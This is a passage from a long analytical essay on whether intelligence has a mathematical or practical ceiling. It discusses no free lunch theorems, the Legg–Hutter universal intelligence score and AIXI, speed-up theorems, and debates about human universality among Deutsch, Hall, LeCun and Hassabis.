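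Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines would rapidly improve themselves far beyond human level. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, since no algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems. If the theorem applied to the real world in this way, it would refute the third premise of the argument against a ceiling, because a new mind would lose as much in some domains as it gained in others.

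Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He pointed out that the theorem is about a world without patterns. If all sequences are equally likely, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is still as likely to land tails as heads next time. Our world does have patterns, and nobody needs a mind that would do well in a world without them.

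His example of a more general method is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of being heads. After four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. A predictor with a built-in belief that heads has a probability of 0.73 does very well with one particular coin. Laplace's rule does nearly as well with that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn about a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, because a person can notice that a sequence goes heads, tails, tails over and over. Laplace's rule would only ever learn that a third of the flips are heads.

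This generality makes predictions only slightly worse when there is no pattern, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose a predictor gets one penalty point whenever it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two points for 1/4, three for 1/8, and so on. Someone who always says 50-50 gets 1,000 points over 1,000 flips, whatever happens. Laplace's rule gets about 1,005 if exactly half the flips are heads, and about 10 if they all are. Using Laplace's rule therefore risks about 5 extra points for a chance to avoid 990, which is a very good bet unless it is almost certain that there is no pattern to find.

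Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, and Chollet has since accepted the key point. His 2019 paper notes that the theorem counts all problems equally, which doesn't describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He still concluded that human intelligence is specialised, but on other grounds. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* also finds the theorems uninteresting as they stand, since we only need minds that do well in most environments. The post raises the possibility, without claiming it is true, that some stronger result makes generalising very hard even in a world with patterns. Such a result would be a more serious objection to the third premise.

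Real data are unusual in how much they can be compressed. Fewer than one in 500,000 binary strings of a given length has a description at least 20 digits shorter than itself, because there are too few short descriptions for the rest. Yet an ordinary compression program can shorten a long English document by thousands of digits. It can also shorten spreadsheets, computer code and uncompressed pictures. So data from very different domains share some simple kinds of regularity, such as repetition, and a method that exploits them will work in many domains.

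This supports the third premise but makes the second harder to defend. The more structure domains share, the more of them a single set of insights will cover, and the sooner a general mind may run out of useful insights to find. Someone who relies on Yudkowsky's reply to defend general intelligence can't also assume that every new domain will require new insights. However, a task with a simple description can still be difficult. For example, a short program can generate a long string of digits that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the program, and working out the program from the digits may be extremely hard.

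### From formulas to hospitals and bridges

Theorems about worst cases are weak evidence about medicine and engineering, whose problems are very different from satisfiability. A type of problem counts as hard if every program is slow on some of its inputs, even if those inputs almost never come up. In one of Wolfram's small Turing machines, the slowest input of 11 digits took 43 steps, while the median took 13. Engineers who check computer chips routinely use satisfiability programs on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and often get an answer quickly, because the formulas have a structure that the programs can exploit. Cryptographers need problems that are hard for nearly every key, because a code that is hard to break only for a few unusual keys is useless.

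As with chess, a useful answer doesn't have to be perfect, but accepting an imperfect answer doesn't always make a problem easy. If each clause in a three-option formula involves three different variables, setting the variables at random satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast program can guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of the clauses above 7/8, even when it's possible to satisfy them all.

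Protein folding shows how misleading a worst-case result can be. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many real proteins well, even though finding the best fold is NP-complete in a simplified model that places the chain on a grid. Living cells depend on proteins that fold reliably, so evolution has presumably eliminated many of the chains that make the general problem hard. AlphaFold could also learn from the many structures that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory.

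Engineers do some of this weeding themselves. If they can't work out whether a bridge design will stand, they can choose one they know how to analyse, so the designs they work with are easier to analyse than a random sample would be. A smarter engineer might be able to use some of the designs that others avoid, but we can't use complexity theory to work out how much better those bridges would be. In medicine, problems are often hard because nobody has yet measured the relevant facts. Complexity theorists assume that the computer is given the whole problem, but a doctor choosing between two drugs may have to wait years for trial results.

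## Whether intelligence has a mathematical maximum

Complexity theorists rate problems one type at a time. To find out whether intelligence as a whole has a maximum, we need a single number for how well an agent does across all problems. The universal intelligence score is the best-known attempt to define one, and it has a maximum. But an agent can have endless room to improve below that maximum, and other ways of adding up an agent's successes have no maximum.

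### The universal intelligence score

Legg and Hutter define the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ stands for an environment, and Σ is a sum over every environment that a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. All programs run on one fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.

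The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit needed to describe the environment halves its weight, so ten more bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They chose to favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

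The score is bounded because V and the sum of the weights are both bounded. Legg and Hutter only include environments whose total reward is at most 1, so V never exceeds 1. The weights also add up to at most 1, because the reference machine accepts no program that begins with another complete program. For example, if 0 and 10 are programs, all the others must start with 11. Those two programs use up a half and a quarter of the available weight, which leaves at most a quarter for the rest. Without this rule, the number of programs could double with each extra bit while the weight of each halved, which was the borderline case in the 2^n example.

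So no agent can score more than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the highest possible score is slightly lower, because one of the environments never gives any reward, whatever the agent does. For any amount, however small, some finite list of environments has all but that amount of the total weight. An agent that does as well as possible on everything in the list has almost nothing to gain from the infinitely many environments that remain.

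The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is. The rules of Go are short, so Go has far more weight than a game with a thousand pages of rules, even if the second game is easier to win. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that is easy because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Some hard tasks therefore have a lot of weight, and a clever agent can gain more from them than from mastering many complex but easy ones.

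The score also rewards generality. Deep Blue scores very low because it does nothing useful outside chess. A program that only keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations should score higher, but it can still fail at simple tasks. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. A program that considers only its next reward will rest, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb. Programs with longer memories and more foresight can do even better, and Legg and Hutter see no point where this series has to stop.

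### AIXI and the agents just below it

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It works out the results of every possible course of action in each environment, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this, partly because no program can calculate K for every environment.

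AIXI has the best average, but it doesn't do best in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. By then, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no by luck and survive.

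Computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter proved this for a version of the score in which later rewards count for less. If each step's reward counts for 95% as much as the one before, everything after the 90th step is worth less than 1% of the possible total. An agent that uses a stored table to copy AIXI for 90 steps and then repeats a single action forever will therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI. The same method gets an agent arbitrarily close to the maximum in Legg and Hutter's original version, because total rewards are capped and the part that arrives after step k shrinks towards zero as k grows.

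This is an impractical way to build an intelligent machine, because the table would need about 10^27 entries even if the agent could observe only two different things at each step. A suitable table exists for every number of steps, but no program can compute them all, since that would amount to computing AIXI.

For the argument from uneven domains, the theorem implies that improvement can continue forever even though the total gain is bounded. No computable agent reaches the maximum of Leike and Hutter's version, but computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it, so for every computable agent there is another with a higher score. In the same way, the telephone operator could always learn another language without ever helping more than 100% of her callers.

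Improvements that are possible in theory may not be practical. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that brute-force approximations to AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. Better approximations exist, but nobody has found one that works well on a large scale.

### What a bounded score leaves open

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter observes that a maximum seems at face value to make an intelligence explosion impossible. Rescaling the intelligence score I to 1/(1−I) would make a perfect score infinite, but he doubts that this solves the problem, because on the original scale a score of 1 is only a thousand times as high as a score of 0.001.

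For some purposes, though, the rescaled measure is the natural one. If I is the chance that a pilot lands safely, then 1/(1−I) is the average number of landings up to and including the first crash. Raising I from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the success rate but increases that average from 100 landings to 1,000, and passengers would care about the average. A measure of intelligence can therefore be bounded even when something valuable that depends on it is unbounded.

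Hutter also suggests that in a society of agents all close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survived or gained power, as a split second decides a race. He calls this "an admittedly weak analogy", but it shows that small gains can still be worth having near the maximum, although the winner may gain only at the loser's expense.

Hutter thinks there is a lot of room above humans on the scale of intelligence, mainly because he extrapolates from other animals. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people are more intelligent than dogs, so he finds it plausible that something could be more intelligent than people. He hesitates because behaviour people once called irrational has often turned out to make sense after they identified the right goal, so we might be better at achieving our goals than we look.

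Hutter argued for an unbounded scale because the real world may be richer than chess without limit. He said it is easy to design a game that would defeat a computer made of all the matter within our reach, but admitted that his argument is difficult to make rigorous. Richness alone also doesn't make the scale unbounded, since the universal intelligence score already includes every game that a computer could run and is still bounded.

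### Sequences that defeat their predictor

A theorem in Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* better supports the idea of endless improvement. It concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before seeing it. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg showed that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited data and computing power.

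Every prediction program fails on some sequence about as complex as the program itself. The proof constructs such a sequence by making each digit the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program gets every digit wrong. The sequence is only slightly more complex than the program, because we can describe it by giving the program and an instruction to reverse its predictions.

A simple program can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random bits and then contains only 0s, a program that always predicts 0 will make about half a million mistakes and then no more. But no simple program can learn every sequence of that complexity.

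We can also improve any program that fails to learn the sequence Legg's proof constructs for it. The new program starts by predicting that sequence, and switches to the old program's predictions after its first error. It can learn every sequence the old program could, plus the one the old program failed on. This proves, for computable predictors with unlimited resources, the stronger premise that the argument from uneven domains needed, that for every system there is a more general one which can master something the first cannot.

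However, the extra sequence may add almost nothing to a predictor's universal intelligence score. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight in the score is about 10^−301. It was also built only to defeat one program, and perhaps nobody will ever come across it. Legg's theorem means that a very general predictor must contain a lot of information, but adding information doesn't necessarily make a predictor more general or more intelligent, since a program can be long because it is full of useless instructions.

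### Programs that can always run faster

Minds can also improve by getting the same answers sooner. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another solves it far faster on all but finitely many inputs, and the gap can be as large as we like. For some problems, if one program takes 2^1000 steps on a long enough input, another takes no more than 1,000, and a third no more than 10.

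Each program in Blum's speed-up theorem may be faster than the previous one only on longer inputs, so the improvements for inputs of any fixed length eventually end. Blum also constructed his problems specially for the proof, and familiar problems can behave quite differently. For example, no method of alphabetizing 1,000 names by comparing two at a time can guarantee to finish in fewer than 8,530 comparisons, and a standard method called merge sort never needs more than 8,977. Merge sort's worst case can therefore be improved by at most about 5%.

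In 1973, Leonid Levin found a single method that is close to the best possible for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. It runs all programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length, and checks whatever they produce. If the best program for a problem is l bits long and needs t steps, Levin's search finds a solution in roughly 2^l × t steps, plus the time spent on checking. The factor 2^l stays the same however long the inputs get, so the enormous speed-ups in Blum's theorem can't happen with these problems.

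Hutter later extended the idea to all well-defined problems. His method searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and spends most of its time running the best program it has found so far. On long inputs it takes roughly five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof. Searching through the proofs also adds a large fixed amount of time. This result doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because the faster programs it guarantees needn't have such proofs.

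In theory, then, we already have methods that nobody can beat by more than a constant factor, but the constants are so large that the methods are useless in practice. If the best program is 100 bits long, Levin's search could take about 10^30 times as long as that program. Computer scientists ignore constant factors when they call a method optimal, so a method can be optimal in this sense and still leave an intelligent programmer plenty of room for improvement.

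The constant also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-bit command for the right program, Levin's search would take only about twice as long as running that program. The choice of language can therefore substitute for a great deal of knowledge, and the universal intelligence score also requires choosing a language.

### The choice of reference machine

Different reference machines give environments different weights, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This hardly matters for prediction, because switching machines changes an ideal predictor's number of errors by at most a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter proved that there is no such guarantee for agents that act.

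The proof starts with an arbitrary habit, such as always playing the same slot machine. It then uses a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. An AIXI built on this reference machine expects to lose all future reward if it breaks the habit, so it never does, and never finds out that this expectation is wrong.

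Suppose 99% of the weight is on the threatening environment. AIXI then expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from breaking the habit, and will keep any habit with a higher expected reward. If the habit is to predict coin flips by a method that is right one time in three, AIXI will do worse than someone who guesses at random.

Such a machine is hard to rule out as unnatural. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine in this example needs only seven extra bits of program to imitate an ordinary one. One could require the reference machine to have a short translation into some standard machine, but Leike points out in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Another proposal was to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer.

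The score itself is just as easy to manipulate by choosing the reference machine. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy nearly the highest possible score. Another machine gives the original AIXI a score close to zero by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first move forever and rewards every other first move.

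Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the choice of machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. They also cited a proof that AIXI performs optimally in the long run wherever any general agent could. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers went further and conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment. That turned out to be false in general, partly because the machine can be badly chosen.

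A maximum still exists despite this objection, because rewards are capped and weights sum to at most 1 on every reference machine. The objection is more serious for Hutter's question about human beings. If a computer could simulate a person, as he assumes, then that person would score near the top of the scale on some reference machine and near the bottom on another. We can't say how much room there is above us on this scale until we have chosen a machine, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to choose.

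### Newer ceilings

The universal intelligence score still shapes how some leading researchers think about the limits of AI. The June 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind and include Legg and Hutter, describes intelligence as a continuum. It runs from human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to "Universal AI", which is AIXI. Real systems can only approach that endpoint from below.

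They place superintelligence far below the theoretical maximum. To qualify, a system must do better on virtually any task than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology. They think AI is unlikely to stall near human level, and that diminishing returns or limits on computing power may determine how far it gets. The theoretical maximum has little effect on that forecast.

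Genewein and colleagues also concede that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. The measure could include only tasks that interest people now or will in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They suspect that the choice of reference machine matters in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data as possible from sources that interest us. People would then effectively set the weights in the average by choosing the data.

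In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) tries to find an upper bound on intelligence that doesn't depend on a reference machine. He argues that it makes no sense to rate software by itself, because what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it. Instead, he describes a system by its vocabulary, the set of distinctions that its body and circuits allow it to make. Within a given vocabulary, the best learner always picks the least restrictive rule that fits the examples. For example, someone who has learnt from three examples to stop at red lights shouldn't conclude that the rule holds only on the weekday when they saw those examples.

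Bennett's upper bound combines this way of learning with the best possible vocabulary for the task. He says the bound can't be reached in practice, because real systems have finite vocabularies, and a very large vocabulary could make tasks intractable. He also thinks more intelligence often wouldn't help. For example, he suggests that making a person more intelligent is unlikely to improve their driving.

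Bennett calls his bound objective. It doesn't depend on a reference machine, but it still requires assuming that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would mean that the environment favors some goals over others. But whether equal weights fit the actual world is an empirical question, as it was with the no free lunch theorem.

In the October 2026 preprint *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues argue that a system's purpose determines which signals count as relevant data. They assume that more data never makes an ideal learner worse and that performance at a fixed purpose has an upper bound. If so, performance must level off as data accumulate, even with unlimited computing power. On their account, progress can resume only if the system changes what it is trying to do or what it ignores.

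The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption. It is reasonable for a purpose like identifying birds, where nobody can do better than getting every bird right, but it fails for proving as many theorems as possible, which has no highest score. Hegelich and colleagues say that the assumption holds trivially when the amount of relevant data is finite, so the case for a ceiling is strongest where there is a limited amount to learn. They also claim that a learner always gets arbitrarily close to the ceiling, but a learner that has levelled off has not necessarily reached it. For example, a student who rereads the first chapter of a textbook forever will stop improving well before learning what the rest of the book could teach.

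They note that changing purposes may not be enough either. If a system can only make new purposes by combining old ones with "and", "or" and "not", three starting purposes give at most 256 distinct purposes, so intelligence again has a maximum. They propose that a system should draw new purposes from questions it can't settle with its current rules. This might provide an endless supply, but we would still need a common scale to tell whether success at the new purposes was worth more than success at the old ones.

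### Averages and totals

The ceiling on universal intelligence doesn't depend on the details of Kolmogorov complexity, because any weighted average of capped rewards has a maximum. If there are infinitely many environments and their weights have a finite sum, only finitely many environments can have weights above any given positive threshold. Legg and Hutter's formula is one way to assign such weights.

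Suppose we keep the same programs and sequences but instead rate a predictor by the highest level of complexity at which it can still learn every sequence. By Legg's theorem, no program can score much higher than its own complexity. But he also proved that for every level there is a program that reaches it, so this score has no maximum.

The cap on rewards is also a choice. If the maximum reward in each environment were 2^K(μ) instead of 1, the larger rewards would exactly cancel the smaller weights. Each environment could then contribute as much as one point to the score, and the total could grow without limit. Whether complex environments really offer such large rewards is an empirical question that the formula doesn't settle.

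An average is the right measure for predicting how well an agent will do in an unknown environment, but we need a total to measure how much a mind could achieve if it were free to take on one domain after another. People who think of intelligence as an average will find a ceiling because the scale they chose for measuring success has a maximum.

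## Whether there is a threshold past which a mind can understand anything

In the argument from uneven domains, minds can become more general without limit, and each step lets them understand something they couldn't before. The main rival view is that generality has a threshold. Minds below it can have only a limited range of ideas, while minds above it are universal, meaning they can in principle understand anything understandable, given enough time and memory. If people are already universal, a superintelligent machine could think faster and remember more than we do, but we could in principle understand any idea it had.

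### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, has made the best-known case for human universality. He starts from Alan Turing's 1936 finding that a single machine can do the work of every other computing machine, if it has the right program and enough memory. A cheap phone can therefore do any calculation that a supercomputer can, although it may take far longer and need extra storage. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch adds that a computer could imitate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as we like. Brains are physical objects, so he concludes that AGI must be possible.

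Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, also argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, because all thinking is computation and a person can carry out any computation. He expects technology to remove the remaining differences in speed and memory, since whatever speeds up machines can also speed up human thought. People have used aids to thinking since they invented writing and tallying. He therefore rejects the worry that machines might one day be to us as we are to insects.

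Deutsch uses "thinking" to mean creating explanations by guessing at them and then criticising the guesses. He argues that even learning from someone else how to make fire requires this, because a child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood has to guess what the groove is for. Chess programs don't think in this sense. They have improved since 1948 by focusing more and more narrowly on moves likely to win, whereas a person can decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead.

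*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* on ideas that no human could grasp. If the obstacle is only speed or memory, computers can help us past it. If it is anything else, Deutsch says, then part of the world is inexplicable, and believing in things that only superhumans could explain is no better than believing in the goddess Persephone. But one mind may be able to explain something that another can't without anything supernatural being involved, just as humans can understand quantum theory and chimpanzees can't. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees are below the threshold, but this assumes that there is only one threshold and that we are above it. Elsewhere in the book he allows that there might be several levels of universality, and says he assumes otherwise only tentatively.

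A commenter on the post distinguishes understanding something from computing it. He imagines trying to teach his kindergarten self how group theory applies to semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols, but he wouldn't know why he was doing it and couldn't work out a step he had forgotten. The commenter also says that when someone can think something through only with a pencil, the understanding belongs to the person and the pencil together. If so, a person who worked through a much smarter mind's thoughts by hand might understand none of them. Turing's result shows that people can carry out the steps, but Deutsch's claim also requires that they can understand the thoughts.

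According to a review of the book on the website Fourmilab, people can explain everything either by persistence or by building the necessary tools, which perhaps include our "intellectually transcendent descendents". Counting descendants as tools makes universality easier to believe but much less interesting, because if we need smarter descendants to explain something, then smarter minds can explain things that we can't.

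### Hall's question about self-improvement

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is some level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He also called this universality, but it differs from Deutsch's property. A person might be able to build a machine exactly as intelligent as its maker, and that machine might be able to build another, without any of them being able to build a more intelligent one.

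Hall also kept the question separate from speed. Extrapolating from the progress of computer chips, he predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast. It could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. But it would still be unable to learn any idea that it had been unable to learn at the old speed.

The evidence against unlimited self-improvement consists mostly of failures. Every animal seems to have a ceiling on what it can learn, and people don't improve themselves exponentially either. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which came closer than most to building on their own discoveries, showed early promise and then stalled. Limits are also to be expected because a learner has to expect some patterns more than others to learn quickly, and it will do badly where those expectations are wrong.

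Hall found the success of science more convincing. One scientist can get stuck with the wrong expectations, but a scientific community has many different expectations, and eventually some of them will suit the problem. He saw no upper bound on what science could learn in the long run. Since a machine with human-level intelligence could be copied into a community of scientists, he concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible. He thought the average individual might fall just short of the threshold even though humanity as a whole had crossed it.

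We can't tell from a few centuries of scientific progress whether science has no limit or only a distant one. Hall's threshold would support the argument from uneven domains, because improvement continues forever above it. Deutsch's threshold is a problem for it, because a mind above that threshold has nothing left to gain except speed, memory and knowledge.

### Whether generality is all or nothing

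*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, defends a sharp threshold in more detail. It claims that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, just as a computer either can or can't run every program. According to the post, people can form a concept of any mathematical object, and they can make complicated things manageable by grouping them, as when they treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market. Some systems may be too complicated to hold in our heads, but the post treats this as a quantitative limit, which pen and paper can help with.

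The post uses tic-tac-toe to illustrate what general intelligence adds. Suppose you forget everything you know about the game, and then someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily, because you could work out from the rules alone that taking the centre square is a good move. An animal that finds a new fruit, according to the post, has to taste it to learn whether it is good. On this account, only a general mind can plan with a concept it has just invented.

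One commenter replied that the threshold for universal computation is extremely low. Even rule 110, the simple cellular automaton described earlier, can run any program if someone sets up its cells correctly. After a machine crosses this threshold, there is no second one, and further progress comes from more memory and better programs. Minds might be similar. Many animals and some neural networks from the 1990s might have crossed the threshold long ago without being able to do much. The author objected that if such a simple general method existed, programmers would have found it and would be using it everywhere. The commenter answered that having a universal machine doesn't make it easier to find useful programs for it.

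The commenter thinks people surpassed other animals because language and culture allowed knowledge to build up. Deutsch's account of prehistory fits this surprisingly well. He says that people were capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years while almost nothing changed, and he blames cultures that suppressed new ideas. A simpler explanation may be that early people had little knowledge to build on. Under either explanation, crossing the threshold had very little effect by itself for a very long time.

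The author also argued that if people weren't fully general, we would constantly meet animals and natural processes we could never understand. The commenter pointed out that the world did seem incomprehensible at first, until people had pooled their observations for long enough. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* suggested that we might also fail to notice what we can't understand, because we couldn't think of it.

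Another reply to the 2023 post accepted that universality is all or nothing but denied that crossing the threshold would cause a sudden jump in ability. Even if the threshold is sharp, the skills that lead up to it can improve smoothly and keep improving afterwards. A child who grasps the rule for making the next number can suddenly count as high as she likes, but for most purposes she is only slightly better at arithmetic than the day before.

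### The claim that people are not general at all

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people never crossed any such threshold. They say evolution made us good at a limited range of tasks that mattered for survival, and we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. He is brilliant compared with other people, but they conclude that humans are bad at chess because programs that aren't particularly hard to write can easily beat him.

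One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes his public argument in December 2025 with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun had said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he granted that we are general over all the problems we can imagine, but said there are many that we can't. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that brains are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that minds that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

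Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and add that it would hardly matter if they were, because with finite time, memory and attention we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the fraction is tiny. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on those facts, and no brain could store more than a negligible share of these rules. But nearly all of them are patternless lists of answers, and, as with the no free lunch theorem, being unable to learn them does us no harm. Stuart Armstrong's example in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, predicting a randomly chosen Turing machine, has a similar weakness, because people seldom need to do that either.

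Chess is a better example, because people do care about it, and it shows that a cheap machine can do a task that is beyond us. But people also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, just as they built sonar without being able to navigate by echoes like a bat. Whether this counts as human generality depends on whether we mean what a person can do unaided or what people can eventually get done, including by building machines.

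Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't be general, because energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that the system has to prepare for every task in advance. A good plumber doesn't practise on every possible leak, and can put her effort into the ones she finds. They recommend judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, including important ones that people can't do. If there are many such tasks, AI has plenty of room to improve beyond human ability, although a collection of specialist systems might make those improvements without any of them being very general.

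### One compact method or a bundle

Comparing people with chimpanzees makes it hard to deny that people are unusually general. Chimpanzees have almost the same genes as we do, and brains about a third the size. Yet people learn algebra, sailing and contract law. Evolution can't have prepared us for each of these separately, so learning them must have something in common. Hall adds that Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. He thinks only a difference in kind can explain such a large difference in results, and suggests that our ancestors had a single general-purpose ability where the Neanderthals had several specialised ones. This is speculative, partly because archaeologists can't observe how Neanderthals thought, and partly because better ways of passing on knowledge could explain the same difference.

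At the other extreme, some tasks are beyond any mind that could fit in the universe. A secure hash function turns any text into a string of digits, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find a text that produces a given string is to try one text after another. With a string of 256 binary digits, a computer that made a billion billion attempts a second would need nearly 4 × 10^51 years on average. Yet anyone with the original text on a slip of paper can give the answer immediately, so a trivial specialist can sometimes outperform a superintelligence.

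Neither fact shows that generality stops at the human level. The gap between chimpanzees and people leaves open whether there is a similar gap above us, and minds at every level fail equally on the hash function. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* says that Yudkowsky sometimes describes possible AIs that are more general than people, such as one that could rewrite its own thinking to write bug-free programs. The post says that such an AI would have the same general intelligence as we do, but would be able to change more of its own mind. This disagreement is mainly about what to call the AI, and on either description it could do something useful that we can't.

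Whether there is such a threshold depends largely on whether general ability comes from one compact method or from many specialised ones. If it comes from one method, a mind that has it can use it in every domain, and further improvements will mostly make the mind faster. If it comes from many, each new method may let the mind understand more domains, and it can keep improving as long as there are useful methods to add.

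Language models show how hard it is to tell the difference from outside. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 can add 3 to it and get 2. In 2023 the post's author attributed this to an enormous stock of ready-made procedures with blanks to fill in, some of them very abstract. He conceded that if there are only so many truly different kinds of problem, a large enough stock would amount to full general intelligence. The commenter thought the history of AI favoured the bundle, because people once believed that logic, strategy games, language and art all required a core of general intelligence, and engineers then found separate ways to automate them.

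José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence, defines generality in a way that works for either kind of mind. An agent with limited resources can't do everything, so he counts it as general if it can do nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Suppose two students each solve 50 of the 100 problems in a book. One solves the 50 easiest, and the other solves all the geometry, including the hardest problems, and little else. They are equally capable, but the first student is more general. If she later solves the easiest 70, she becomes more capable but no more general, because she could already solve every problem up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. An agent can therefore be as general as possible under this definition and still become more capable.

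### A chess match with pencil and paper

LeCun and Hassabis could both be right about chess. Suppose Carlsen had unlimited paper and a printout of a program that plays better than he does. In one sense, nothing about the program's chess would be beyond him, because each step is something like adding two numbers or copying one from a list. He could carry out the steps by hand, and his moves would be as good as the computer's.

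Suppose the computer performs a billion steps a second and thinks for two hours in each game. At one step a second, without sleeping, Carlsen would need about 228,000 years for a single game and about 2.7 million for a match of twelve. He might also learn nothing about why the moves were good. Being able to compute something in principle is therefore almost no evidence that a person could do it in a lifetime.

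Deutsch answers that technology can make up the difference. With a computer, Carlsen could have the moves at once, but the computer would be supplying the ability he lacks. Even if engineers built it into his brain so smoothly that he experienced its calculations as his own thoughts, the result would be a more capable mind than the one he has now. Deutsch gives a reason to think people could keep up with machines by improving themselves, which is compatible with there being a great deal to gain from improvement.

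### What universality would leave of the argument

If people are universal, and mastering a domain means being able to understand it eventually, then the argument's third premise is false for minds like ours. But if mastering a domain means being able to do useful work in it with realistic amounts of time and memory, a universal mind can still master new domains by becoming faster. How much it gains depends on the problem. If a task takes n² steps for an input of length n, a mind a thousand times as fast can handle inputs about 32 times as long in the same time. If the task takes 2^n steps, the same speedup only raises the manageable length from 100 to about 110.

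Better methods can matter far more than faster hardware. Levin's search is universal for problems whose solutions are quick to check, but it could take 10^30 times as long as a program written by someone who understood the problem. Two universal minds could differ by the same factor. Anyone who says that only speed and memory separate us from a superintelligence has to count this gap as a difference in speed, even though it includes most of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

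Universality would also not reduce the number of domains. There could still be easy and hard problems at every scale, and a universal mind could keep mastering new ones forever. But it could do so by studying, without becoming more intelligent, just as a biologist can keep finding new beetles with her usual methods.

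## How data and chance limit skill within one domain

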